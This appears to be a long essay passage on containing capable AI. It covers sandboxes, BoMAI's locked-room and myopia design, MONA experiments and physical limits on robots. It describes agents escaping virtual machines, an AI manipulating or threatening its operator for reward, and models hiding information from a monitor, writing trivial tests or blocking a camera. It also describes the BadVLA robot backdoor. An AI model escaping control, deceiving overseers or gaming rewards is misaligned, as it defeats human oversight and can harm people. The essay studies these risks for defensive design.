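Exits also reopen after somebody has closed them. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose posts appear in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), explained in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Any of them might need one more connection for a good reason. Each request that somebody grants opens the system a little, even if nobody decides to open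 it. The remedy is to require the same approval for a new opening as for a new door in a secure room, and to search regularly for openings that nobody approved.

OpenAI also puts barriers in series. In August, it described controls that should block internet access even if an attacker takes over one service. By November, it was running models in sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that software keeps apart from the real one), on a cluster of computers with no internet connection. But the same agents that found flaws in the service connections also found ways out of virtual machines. The skill that defeats one software barrier is likely to help with the next, so a very capable attacker could cause several to fail. Barriers of different kinds should be closer to independent, since hacking skill does not help an AI get through a concrete wall.

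The agents also found that supposedly separate tasks could communicate through hardware they shared. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between its users. Guarding a single exit doesn't block such a path, because the information doesn't pass through the exit.

### Failures, queues and fires

When a room has only one exit, no other check remains if the guard makes a mistake or somebody persuades the guard to open the door. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a lock that needs two keys, held by different people or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient". Banks use the same arrangement for safe-deposit boxes. Two keys help only as far as the keyholders judge independently, so a junior guard who always turns the key when the senior one does adds very little protection.

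A single exit also causes queues, which can undo the protection. Suppose each crossing takes an average of six minutes, so the door can handle ten people an hour. In the standard queue model, with random arrivals and varying crossing times, the average wait is six minutes when five people arrive an hour and 54 minutes when nine do. People who wait an hour at a door start to prop it open, wave colleagues through or ask for another one. In *An overview of the ICD 705 requirements*, Adamo Security, a company that builds secure rooms, recommends a secondary door for large, busy facilities. A second door saves staff a walk through the whole room and reduces wear on the main door, which matters in a shielded room because worn doors leak.

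The simplest way to shorten the queue is to have fewer people cross, perhaps by letting them work inside. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubts that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

The layout that best contains an AI, with doors in series along a single exit, is the worst one for the people who work with it if there is a fire. If each door has a 1% chance of jamming, people who must pass through two doors in series have about a 2% chance of being trapped. With two separate exits, the chance is only 0.01%, as long as one fire doesn't block both.

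Secure buildings deal with this by adding doors that work only as emergency exits. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules require such a door to have no way in from outside, an alarm that is active at all hours, and a local siren that sounds when the door opens. *UFC 4-171-05*, an older US military building guide, also allows the door to open after a short delay and to have no handle or other hardware on the outside.

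An alarmed door does not stop anyone, so it provides only part of complete mediation. It relies on what Saltzer and Schroeder call compromise recording, which ensures that a breach cannot go unnoticed. In their example, a thief can get papers out of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but only by damaging the cabinet. This works well for stolen papers if guards can stop the thief or the owner can change the plans they describe, but less well for an AI's message, which may have taken effect before anyone arrives. The intelligence rules give guards up to 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, or five if secrets are left in the open and the room has no further layers of security around it.

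An emergency door also gives the AI a reason to cause an emergency, or to convince the operator that there is one. The fire alarm and door release should therefore be on circuits that the AI's computer cannot reach, and guards should meet anyone who comes out. The room that Cohen and colleagues designed has no quick way out. An operator who falls ill must end the episode and then wait for the apparatus to make the exit safe.

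## How ending the task when the door opens removes the motive to reach outside

Cohen and colleagues designed a room for their algorithm, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), so that opening the door also ends its task. Their main claim is that once BoMAI understands its situation, it has nothing to gain from influencing the world outside, even if it can see exactly how to do so.

Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI to avoid a problem with very capable reinforcement learning systems. The makers of such a system hope that it can get reward only by doing its task, but it might get more by taking control of whatever provides the reward and stopping people from regaining control. More generally, the instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with almost any goal are likely to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Cohen and colleagues offer BoMAI as an exception.

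At each step, BoMAI prints a message of limited length on the screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can ask to leave at any time. Before the door opens, the computer fills in every remaining step of the episode with an empty reply and a reward of 0. A time limit stops an episode from lasting forever. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

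The operator is there to judge the answers, not as a safety measure. An automatic scorer could do this for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write a program that reliably scores a research proposal.

### The argument

The informal version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and leaving ends the episode.
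3. By that time, every reward for the episode is already fixed.
4. So no effect on the outside world can increase the reward that BoMAI is trying to maximise.

The quantity BoMAI maximises is the expected reward over the remaining steps of the episode:

V = E[ r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1) | h ]

Here an episode has m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1, and j is the current step. The reward at step j is r(j), and h is the history of everything exchanged between BoMAI and the operator. E is the probability-weighted average over what might happen next. The history includes earlier episodes, so BoMAI can learn from them, but the sum stops at the end of the current one. This makes BoMAI a myopic agent, which chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode, though it plans as far ahead as it can within that episode.

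Cohen and colleagues also draw the argument as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first can affect the second. BoMAI's action affects the state of the room, which includes the operator. That state affects the next reply and reward, which affect BoMAI's next action. The outside world has its own chain of states. Arrows join the two chains only between episodes, when the operator can walk out and come back. An action can therefore affect the outside world, and the outside world can affect rewards in the next episode, but no path leads from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

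This method requires both a sealed room and a myopic AI, meaning one that cares only about reward in the current episode. With an internet connection, even a myopic AI could act on the outside world to take control of its reward before the episode ended. An AI that cared about later episodes could use the operator to prepare for them, even if the room were perfectly sealed.

The argument still holds if some signals leak out of the room. A leaked signal doesn't by itself give BoMAI a motive to reach outside, because the signal's effects would also have to come back and raise a reward before the episode ended. Anyone who opened the door to help BoMAI would end the episode and set the remaining rewards to zero.

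### Ten steps

Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 at each, for a total of 6. If BoMAI talked the operator into leaving after step 4 to do something for it outside, opening the door would end the episode and the last six steps would add nothing. BoMAI's total would be 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, whatever the operator did outside.

The comparison changes if the AI also counts reward from later episodes. Suppose the operator, once outside, can arrange for every later reward to be 1 instead of 0.6. Each later episode is then worth 10 instead of 6.

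| Episodes the AI counts | Honest work | Operator leaves after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Current one only | 6 | 2.4 |
| Current one and the next | 12 | 12.4 |
| Current one and the next ten | 66 | 102.4 |

A single extra episode is enough to reverse the preference. The AI loses 3.6 by leaving early and gains 4 in each later episode if the plan succeeds, so an AI that takes n later episodes into account prefers the plan if its chance of success is above 0.9/n. With a thousand later episodes, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. This calculation assumes that the AI loses only the 3.6 if the plan fails, but a real AI might also fear that its operators would shut it down.

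As a side effect, the zeros give BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen published a draft of the design in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered cash prizes for good objections. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would earn more reward by answering no, because a yes would send the operator out the door. Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one reward for the whole episode at any time, and Cohen agreed that this was possible.

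### Rewards set in silicon

Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in their own argument that, according to Cohen's post, took months to notice. The rewards are supposed to be fixed once the door opens, but the computer stores them in memory as numbers that somebody could change afterwards.

Whether this matters depends on which world-model BoMAI adopts. World-models are programs that predict the next reply and reward from what has happened so far, and BoMAI learns about its surroundings by comparing them. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. The two make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so ordinary experience can't show which is right.

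They lead to different actions, however. Suppose BoMAI believes that the stored numbers are what count, and it sees a way to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes all ten numbers to 1. It then expects a total of 10 from talking the operator into leaving after step 4, compared with 6 from honest work. BoMAI again has a motive to reach outside, even though it is still myopic and nobody has breached the room.

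Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with the right arrows does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about what causes what.

### A penalty on memory

Experience cannot show which of the two world-models is right, so the fix has to favour the right one from the start. BoMAI gives every world-model a starting weight, called a prior, then raises the weights of those that predict well and lowers the rest. At the start of each episode, it plans as if the model with the most weight were true. If two models always make the same predictions, their weights change by the same factor, so the one with the higher prior keeps the higher weight.

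Each world-model in the design is a Turing machine, the simple idealised computer that mathematicians use to reason about computation. It has two working memories. The smaller one has ℓ cells, and the machine can use it during an episode. The other has no size limit, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The prior is proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.1, each extra cell of episode memory divides a model's starting weight by ten. Other things being equal, a model that needs six more cells than its rival starts with a millionth of its rival's weight.

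Limiting memory during the episode penalises the dangerous model because the machine has to produce each reward before the episode ends. If the reward depends on what the operator will do after leaving, the machine must work out those outside events in advance, using the small memory. If the reward is what the operator enters, the machine can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends and then update it with unlimited memory. An AI that plans with the frozen model has no reason to try to change the outside world, because in that model nothing outside changes until it is too late to affect the reward.

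Earlier drafts penalised computing time instead of memory, and the room needed an "amnesia antechamber", meant to make operators forget the episode. The memory penalty made the antechamber unnecessary. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) then extended the penalty to a model's internal states as well as its memory cells. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell, so information stored in the states would otherwise have gone unpenalised.

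### The assumption and the theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts match something in the real world that does not depend on outside effects of the AI's actions in that episode. Their proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that any non-benign world-model that is accurate enough about the actions BoMAI actually takes needs more episode memory than a perfectly accurate model does. The intuition is that modelling a room and the world around it takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

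From this they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

lim (β → 0) P[ from some episode onwards, BoMAI's chosen world-model is always benign ] = 1

The proof combines the assumption with the fact that, with probability 1, BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate about the actions BoMAI takes. It also uses the fact that, if β is small enough, the chosen model very probably ends up using no more episode memory than the true model. To be chosen, a harmful model would then have to be that accurate and use that little memory, which the assumption rules out.

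The claim about memory comes from treating all the oversized models as one combined model and comparing it with the true one. The chance that the combined model keeps returning to predict at least c times better than the true model is at most 1/c. A small β gives the true model a larger starting weight. If that weight is more than 100 times the combined weight of the oversized models, there is at most a 1% chance that they keep regaining the larger weight.

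How small β must be depends on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows. A harsh penalty probably also makes BoMAI slower to learn, since it needs more evidence before it will accept a detailed model. Cohen acknowledged a similar trade-off for the earlier penalty on computing time.

The same paper proves that BoMAI becomes capable, eventually earning at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would, apart from differences that shrink towards zero. The mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses the actions in some episodes. BoMAI asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and these requests die away over time. Cohen and colleagues use a mentor because an AI that explored freely might try disastrous actions to see whether they earned reward. This result depends on a separate assumption, that the true description of the world is among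 the models BoMAI considers.

### Ten control tasks

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption comes from ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. Cohen and colleagues measured each task's size by the number of values that describe its state. For each task, they picked the agent with the narrowest neural network among those that scored above the median, and used the width of its widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory.

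Larger tasks tended to have wider networks. A task with two values had a network 20 units wide, tasks with eight values had networks of 64 and 128 units, and those with 24 values had networks of 400 and 1,600 units.

This is weak support, partly because ten points is a small sample. The networks of 400 and 1,600 units come from two versions of the same walking task, so something other than the size of the state matters a good deal. Leaderboard entrants were trying to score well and had little reason to find the smallest network that would work. The assumption is about predictive models, but at least four of the ten agents learned which actions earned reward without building a model that predicts the environment.

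The comparison also doesn't test the relevant case, because the assumption concerns a room and a world that contains it, whereas a pole and a spacecraft are separate systems. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next step is to compare an environment with a larger one that includes it, but they had found no data of that kind. They call their evidence preliminary and offer it mainly to show that the assumption is testable.

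Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that a model that is not benign may not correspond to anything recognisable in the real world. The assumption has to exclude these models too, and it is not obvious that they are large.

### Before the limit

The theorem guarantees good behaviour from some episode onwards, but gives no way to tell which one. It would still hold if BoMAI planned with a harmful model in episode 3 million.

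Cohen and colleagues reply informally that BoMAI should learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate in the first few episodes. An elaborate plan for the outside world would require detailed knowledge of a place BoMAI never observes directly, and that should take much longer to acquire. BoMAI would therefore learn that it had nothing to gain from acting on the outside world before it knew enough to be dangerous. This is plausible, but it depends on how much operators tell BoMAI about the world. An operator who wants help with cancer research will type in a great deal of such information, and anyone who gave BoMAI a large library to read would also supply a lot.

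Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether an earlier version of the theorem needed the amnesia antechamber, or any other special measure against models that treat the stored numbers as the reward. When a false model leads an AI to do something it would not do under the true model, the result is evidence against the false model. In the limit, the AI can therefore make only a finite number of such mistakes, with or without special measures. Cohen answered that the measures were there so that the proof would not depend on the AI trying dangerous actions and learning from them. Christiano was not convinced that they achieved this, because things other than memory could cause the same problem. He also pointed out that results of this kind assume that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way, so a guarantee that mistakes will eventually stop is little help if the first one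 is a catastrophe.

Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world, alongside a vast number of alternative worlds, and search every possible plan for the episode. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, which plays a perfect game of chess by examining every line of play. Minimax is far too slow to do this in practice, but it came long before AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level. They hope that practical systems will one day borrow BoMAI's safety features in the same way.

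The room and the door rule would be easy enough to use with today's neural networks. The prior would be harder to use because these networks do not contain a list of weighted world-models to which β^ℓ could be applied. Cohen accepted in the discussion that anyone who builds a practical approximation will have to check whether it is still benign.

### What the operator does next

Even if the room is perfect, the operator eventually leaves it. BoMAI has no incentive to affect what happens after that, but it has a strong incentive to influence the operator beforehand. In the ten-step example, persuading the operator to enter a reward of 1 at every step raises BoMAI's total from 6 to 10.

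Dai worried that BoMAI might give the operator a worldview in which the AI deserves generous rewards, and that the operator might then spread that worldview outside. BoMAI would not have intended this, but the harm could still be serious. Cohen replied that an unintended side effect is unlikely to be catastrophic, because most people with a strange new conviction do not take over the world, and BoMAI gains nothing by helping them. Cohen also suggested putting a second operator in the room, who could watch the first for signs of manipulation and end the episode. If that failed, people could adjust the design and try again. Dai thought that repeated adjustment would raise the chance of eventually running into a catastrophic kind of manipulation.

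Another commenter noticed that this limits how useful BoMAI can be. BoMAI will solve a problem only if that is easier than manipulating the operator; otherwise it will manipulate the operator. Making operators harder to manipulate would help, but the commenter feared that it would also make other routes to high reward more attractive, including physical ones. Cohen disagreed that the safety comes from the easy reward inside the room. He argued that BoMAI lacks outside goals if and only if the room is secure, regardless of how easily it can fool the operator.

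BoMAI could also threaten the operator with harm to the outside world unless it received high rewards, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the harm afterwards. Cohen and colleagues consider this a more serious concern than ordinary deception, but they do not find it extremely dangerous, for two reasons. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. A threat to destroy humanity is also probably not the most believable threat BoMAI could make.

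The reply is sound if the operator stays calm and recognises everything BoMAI has asked for. It is weaker if the operator has unknowingly become BoMAI's agent, for example by taking out a design with a hidden fault. Doing nothing would then mean ignoring all of BoMAI's answers, including the useful ones. By contrast, an operator who gives in mainly spoils the rewards, which is a much smaller problem than a catastrophe outside.

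Dai raised a subtler possibility, that BoMAI in one episode might cooperate with itself in the episodes before and after, without communicating, so that each gets more reward. Cohen replied that BoMAI judges an action only by what the action causes, so it has no reason to join a bargain that works without any causal connection.

The door rule can also protect other designs, such as AI safety via debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Each debater could gain by seizing enough power to settle the debate in its own favour. Cohen and colleagues propose locking both debaters in a room with the judge and making both lose if the door opens early.

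### Are trained systems myopic?

BoMAI is myopic because its designers made it maximise a sum of rewards that stops at the end of the episode. AI companies make their agents by training neural networks, so whether the argument applies to those agents depends on what the training rewards and what the network learns from it.

Training usually optimizes for reward over the whole episode. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language models to act over many steps, describes a common arrangement in which the only reward comes at the end and the discount factor is typically 1. A reward is multiplied by the discount factor for each step of delay, so with a factor of 1 the final reward counts in full towards the first action. BoMAI also plans to the end of its episode, but it does so behind a locked door. An agent that can use the live internet during an episode can act on the outside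 world, and the effects can come back to it before its reward is decided. Giving the agent a stored copy of the web instead, as OpenAI now does, prevents much of this.

Episodes are also getting longer. *KLong* (2026) presents an agent for extremely long tasks, trained with gradually extended time limits. A longer episode gives a plan more time to succeed before the reward is fixed.

Researchers are also trying to give agents more frequent feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, covers many methods for rewarding individual steps, mostly to make learning easier when the final reward is far away. But frequent rewards do not make an agent myopic if training still adds them all up.

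Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, showed this in experiments at Google DeepMind and tested a stricter kind of myopia. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to choose each action for the reward of that step alone:

reward for a step = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent learns long plans only if they make sense to the overseer in advance. An agent that is myopic in this sense disregards rewards after the current step, whereas BoMAI disregards only those after the current episode.

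The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It scored well on its own tests, and its code was poor. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.
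- In a loan task, a model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The team had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor did not notice it. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
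- In a simple grid game, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The MONA agent did not.

MONA stopped working when the overseer's approval depended on results. In the loan task, the hidden signals came back when the team based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided. BoMAI's room physically prevents the reward from depending on an answer's results outside, because the operator has to score the answer before anyone can try it there.

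Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid game. In the original team's published data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve of. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so this agent may have learned too little to cheat.

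Even when this kind of myopia works, an agent that learns only the plans its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that nobody would have thought of, such as move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They developed it for systems well beyond human ability, whose plans people may be unable to check.

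They also warn that MONA removes a reason for training to produce long-range schemes but does not guarantee that the trained model has none. The same is true of any attempt to train BoMAI's kind of myopia into a neural network. Training adjusts the network according to the reward in each episode, but the network may end up with some other aim that earned just as much reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes several aims an AI might have. It might want high reward in the current episode, as BoMAI does, or want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want people to deploy it, regardless of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that such aims are plausible for the same reasons as reward-seeking, since they too are simple and need no unnecessary reasoning.

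During training, an AI that wanted deployment could look like a myopic one, because earning high reward is a good way to get deployed. The two would behave differently in the locked room, where losing 3.6 points is enough to keep the myopic BoMAI from sending the operator out after step 4. An AI that wanted deployment would give up those points if the operator left to arrange its release.

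## Limiting the AI's body: limbs, tools and reach

BoMAI has no body and can only print text on a screen. An embodied AI, which senses and acts through a robot or other physical body, could use its actuators to escape containment by pushing the door, pressing the button that opens it, or plugging a cable into a socket left in the wall.

Ordinary faults also matter more once software controls a motor. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes how a late command spoils some data when testers run the robot in simulation, but can move a powered arm once they connect the software to real hardware.

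Armstrong argues in a footnote to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that an AI with a body can also be kept in a box, so boxing would still be possible if intelligence requires a body, as some researchers think. The body stays inside the box, and the AI interacts with the outside world only through questions. The walls then have to withstand the body, and an operator who shares the room, as in the design by Cohen and colleagues, needs protection from it.

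### From no limbs to a power switch

The most thorough limit is to give the AI no actuators at all, so that it cannot turn a handle. Few computers meet this condition strictly, because a program can speed up or slow down a cooling fan. A computer connected to a building's controls may also be able to work the ventilation or a powered door. A careful builder would run the fans at a fixed speed from a separate circuit and keep the building's controls off the AI's computer. The AI could still affect the outside world through stray signals and its answers.

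If the task needs an arm, bolting the base to the floor keeps the machine in one place. If the machine has to move about, a tether can limit how far it goes. A tethered robot can reach roughly the combined length of its tether, its arm and anything it holds. With a 2-metre tether, a 0.8-metre arm and a 1-metre pole, it can touch a switch about 3.8 metres from the anchor. It can also throw things further, and a robot with good hands may unfasten the tether unless doing so requires a tool it does not have.

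Builders can also restrict how far each joint turns. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines several spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everything the arm, its tool and its load could sweep through. The restricted space is the part they can still reach after builders fit limits, and the operating space is the part that the current program uses. Only the restricted space matters for containment, because a different command can move the arm out of its operating space.

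ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots, covers mechanical, electromechanical and software limits on movement. Its first part is *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). A mechanical limit can be a steel block that the arm runs into, and an electromechanical one can be a switch that cuts the motor's power. A software limit is a program that blocks commands to move the arm any further. The steel block is the best choice against a capable AI because it runs no code. Halving an arm's reach cuts the volume it can sweep to about an eighth, but limits on the joints don't stop a conveyor belt or a careless colleague from bringing something within reach.

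Caps on speed and force mainly protect people from injury. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so slowing a 20-kilogram arm from 2 metres a second to 0.25 cuts its energy from 40 joules to about 0.6. It also gives anyone watching more time to react. But a slow, weak arm can still press a button or push in a network plug. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 created a class of very weak robots with lighter control requirements, because they pose no significant hazard. That is reasonable for preventing injuries, but a very weak robot next to the door release would seriously weaken a room's containment.

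Tools can undo several of these limits. Manufacturers sell hundreds of attachments for robot arms, including grippers, welding torches, cutters and drills. Microsoft's internal rules, *Robot Safety Basics*, call for barriers that "cannot be defeated intentionally without the use of tools". Such a barrier may stop a bare gripper but not one holding a screwdriver. Some robots change their own attachments, so the rack of spares belongs outside the fence. Keeping out spare parts also makes it harder for the AI to build anything, which was Armstrong's main worry about moving parts. The robot still has the objects its task requires, and it could use a heavy workpiece as a hammer.

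The weakest of these limits is an external power supply that people can cut. It works whatever the AI is trying to do, provided that the robot has no battery and can't reach the switch. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and cutting the power doesn't undo what the robot has already done. OSHA also warns that capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can store energy inside a robot, and that an arm may drop when it loses hydraulic pressure.

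### The fenced robot cell

Factories combine several of these limits in a robot cell, usually a fenced area around a fixed arm. Cells are covered by the second part of ISO 10218, the industrial robot safety standard. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says that ISO revised both parts in 2025 after nearly eight years of work. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new first part requires more than 20 safety functions, which are automatic protective actions such as stopping the arm when a gate opens. The 2011 edition required only a few.

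That gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Some gates also stay locked until the robot has stopped moving. Microsoft requires each cell to have a protective stop, which a gate or sensor triggers, and an independent emergency stop, usually a large red button. The robot must not restart automatically when somebody puts a guard back in place.

Some cells use a light curtain, laser scanner or camera in place of part of the fence. These devices do not hold anyone back, so they must detect a person far enough away for the robot to stop in time. The required gap is the separation distance, which ISO defines in a second standard, ISO 13855, under the title *Safety of machinery* (2024). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

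S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres. K is the person's approach speed, 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. T is the time in seconds from when the sensor reacts until the danger has passed, normally because the robot has stopped. D (D with the subscript DS in the standard) is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor reacts. Z is an allowance for measurement errors and similar factors.

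DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers, works through an example with a camera system mounted above a robot. The system and the robot together take 0.3 seconds to stop. The camera reliably detects objects at least 55 millimetres across, so a hand and forearm could reach 388 millimetres into the zone unnoticed. DGUV allows another 50 millimetres for errors in locating the person and 55 for how far a body part must enter before the camera registers it:

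S = (1,600 × 0.3) + 388 + 50 + 55 = 480 + 493 = 973 mm

The edge of the camera's zone must therefore be at least 973 millimetres from anything the robot can reach. With a coarser camera that detects only objects at least 70 millimetres across, a whole outstretched arm could enter the zone unnoticed, so D rises to 850 millimetres and the separation distance to 1,450 millimetres.

If the robot can travel, the 2024 edition adds a term for its movement. A robot that approached the person at 1,000 millimetres a second for the full 0.3 seconds would add 300 millimetres, bringing the total to 1,273. The robot-cell standard came out three months after this edition but still cites the 2010 edition, which groups the terms differently.

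### A machine that is not trying to get out

All of this protects people from a machine that is not trying to leave. The second part of ISO 10218 covers the intended use of a cell and the misuse its builder could be expected to foresee. An arm that keeps trying to defeat its own fence falls outside both, unless the builder happens to think of it. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate distances for people who walk or reach towards the machine, and excludes running, jumping and objects that the machine throws out. A builder who used it to contain a robot would get a distance based on how a person approaches the machine, not on how the robot might get out.

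The formula also depends on the robot stopping. If the AI could block or ignore the stop signal, T would have no upper limit, and no distance would be enough. Singh and colleagues therefore want emergency stops and interlocks to limit the robot's energy independently of the AI model. In their example, a software stop command gets stuck in the same jammed message queue as the robot's other commands, so it isn't independent. They recommend sending the robot outdated and delayed commands, recording how the safety relay responds, and checking that the robot does not regain dangerous powers unnoticed when the system recovers.

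Protecting people can also work against containment. Microsoft requires safety guards to unlock easily from the inside, with or without power, wherever a person could be fully inside the fenced space. A robot with a hand can operate the same release. The interlock should stop the robot as the gate opens, unless the robot has already disabled the switch. People disable safeguards that slow them down, and DGUV advises designing detection zones so that workers have little incentive to bypass them, but a capable AI with a reason to leave would have a stronger incentive than workers do.

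ISO 13855 requires restart buttons to be out of reach of anyone inside the fence, so that nobody can start the machine while standing next to it. A robot inside would also have trouble reaching them, although the distances are based on human arms.

A cell can contain a robot and still fail to protect a worker who is inside with it. In one accident listed in an OSHA presentation, a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against the guardrail of its cell.

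Years of normal production provide little evidence about whether a cell would hold a robot that tried to leave. A better test would be to have a skilled person drive the robot by remote control and try to open the gate, reach the restart button or get an object over the fence. A very capable AI might still find a way that the driver missed.

### Walking robots

Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, large AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These robots are harder to predict than a welding arm that repeats one program. Singh and colleagues discuss BadVLA, an attack in which somebody tampers with such a model so that the robot performs ordinary tasks well but moves differently when a certain object comes into view. The attack has worked in simulation but may not carry over unchanged to real robots. It is still a good argument for physical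 limits, because a bolt or a steel block restricts the robot's movement even if testing missed the trigger.

An emergency stop can itself be dangerous on a walking robot. A fixed arm that loses power generally stays in place, despite hazards such as a dropped load, but a two-legged robot may fall over. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and quotes a safety engineer's warning that one could crush somebody. The German company Neura Robotics says its 176-pound model tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. The American company Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases. A fence around a two-legged robot has to leave room for a fall, which can reach about the robot's own height beyond its feet.

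The robot-cell standard leaves out the hazards of mobility. The British standards body BSI proposed a new standard, noting that existing ones did not cover robots that must keep balancing, and ISO approved work on it in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. By mid-2026 they had a committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Like the cell standard, it covers intended use and foreseeable misuse in workplaces closed to the public.

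Until then, the simplest answer is to keep the robots away from people. Mint reports that robots made by Agility, a company in Oregon, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The robots are doing commercial work rather than being tested, but the cage is still a traditional robot cell, with a walking robot inside. Microsoft instead requires a trained user to escort mobile service robots that have no set path, or to keep them in direct view. This relies on the user to notice trouble and stop the robot in time.

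Mint also mentions two recent mishaps. One humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told the paper they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. Nothing suggests that either robot was trying to escape. Both mishaps happened in public settings, which the industrial standards don't cover.

Manufacturers would like to do without the cage, which means relying more on software. The chip designer Nvidia has announced a safety system that reads sensor data and stops a humanoid when conditions become dangerous. Its robotics director, Amit Goel, told Mint that the robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" must communicate often. This should prevent needless stops, but it also gives the AI a channel to the system meant to restrain it, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Singh and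 colleagues ask for. In a containment room, a hard-wired stop that takes no messages from the AI should back up any such system.

Research and standards for these robots have mostly addressed safety and performance rather than containment. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports on a new international standard for testing how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that does well in those tests can also cross barriers that would stop a wheeled robot, so its score is useful to anyone designing a barrier to contain it.

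### Acting without limbs

Limits on an AI's body don't restrict the effects of what it writes. If the AI writes a program and somebody runs it in a factory, the program may control robots that the AI has never seen. A workshop can make a machine part from the AI's drawing, and a person can carry out physical tasks for the AI by following its instructions. The only protection here is for somebody to check the program or the drawing before anyone uses it, and the more advanced the work is, the less likely the checker is to understand what it does.

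## No windows: limiting what the AI can learn about the outside

Most plans to harm people outside the room require facts about the outside world, and a sealed room can withhold some of them. For example, an AI can more easily write a program that damages a factory if it knows which machines the factory uses. A window here means anything from which the AI can learn about the world beyond its task, such as a web search, a news feed, the operator's name or the model number of the computer. Builders leave out glass windows mainly for a different reason, to stop light from getting out.

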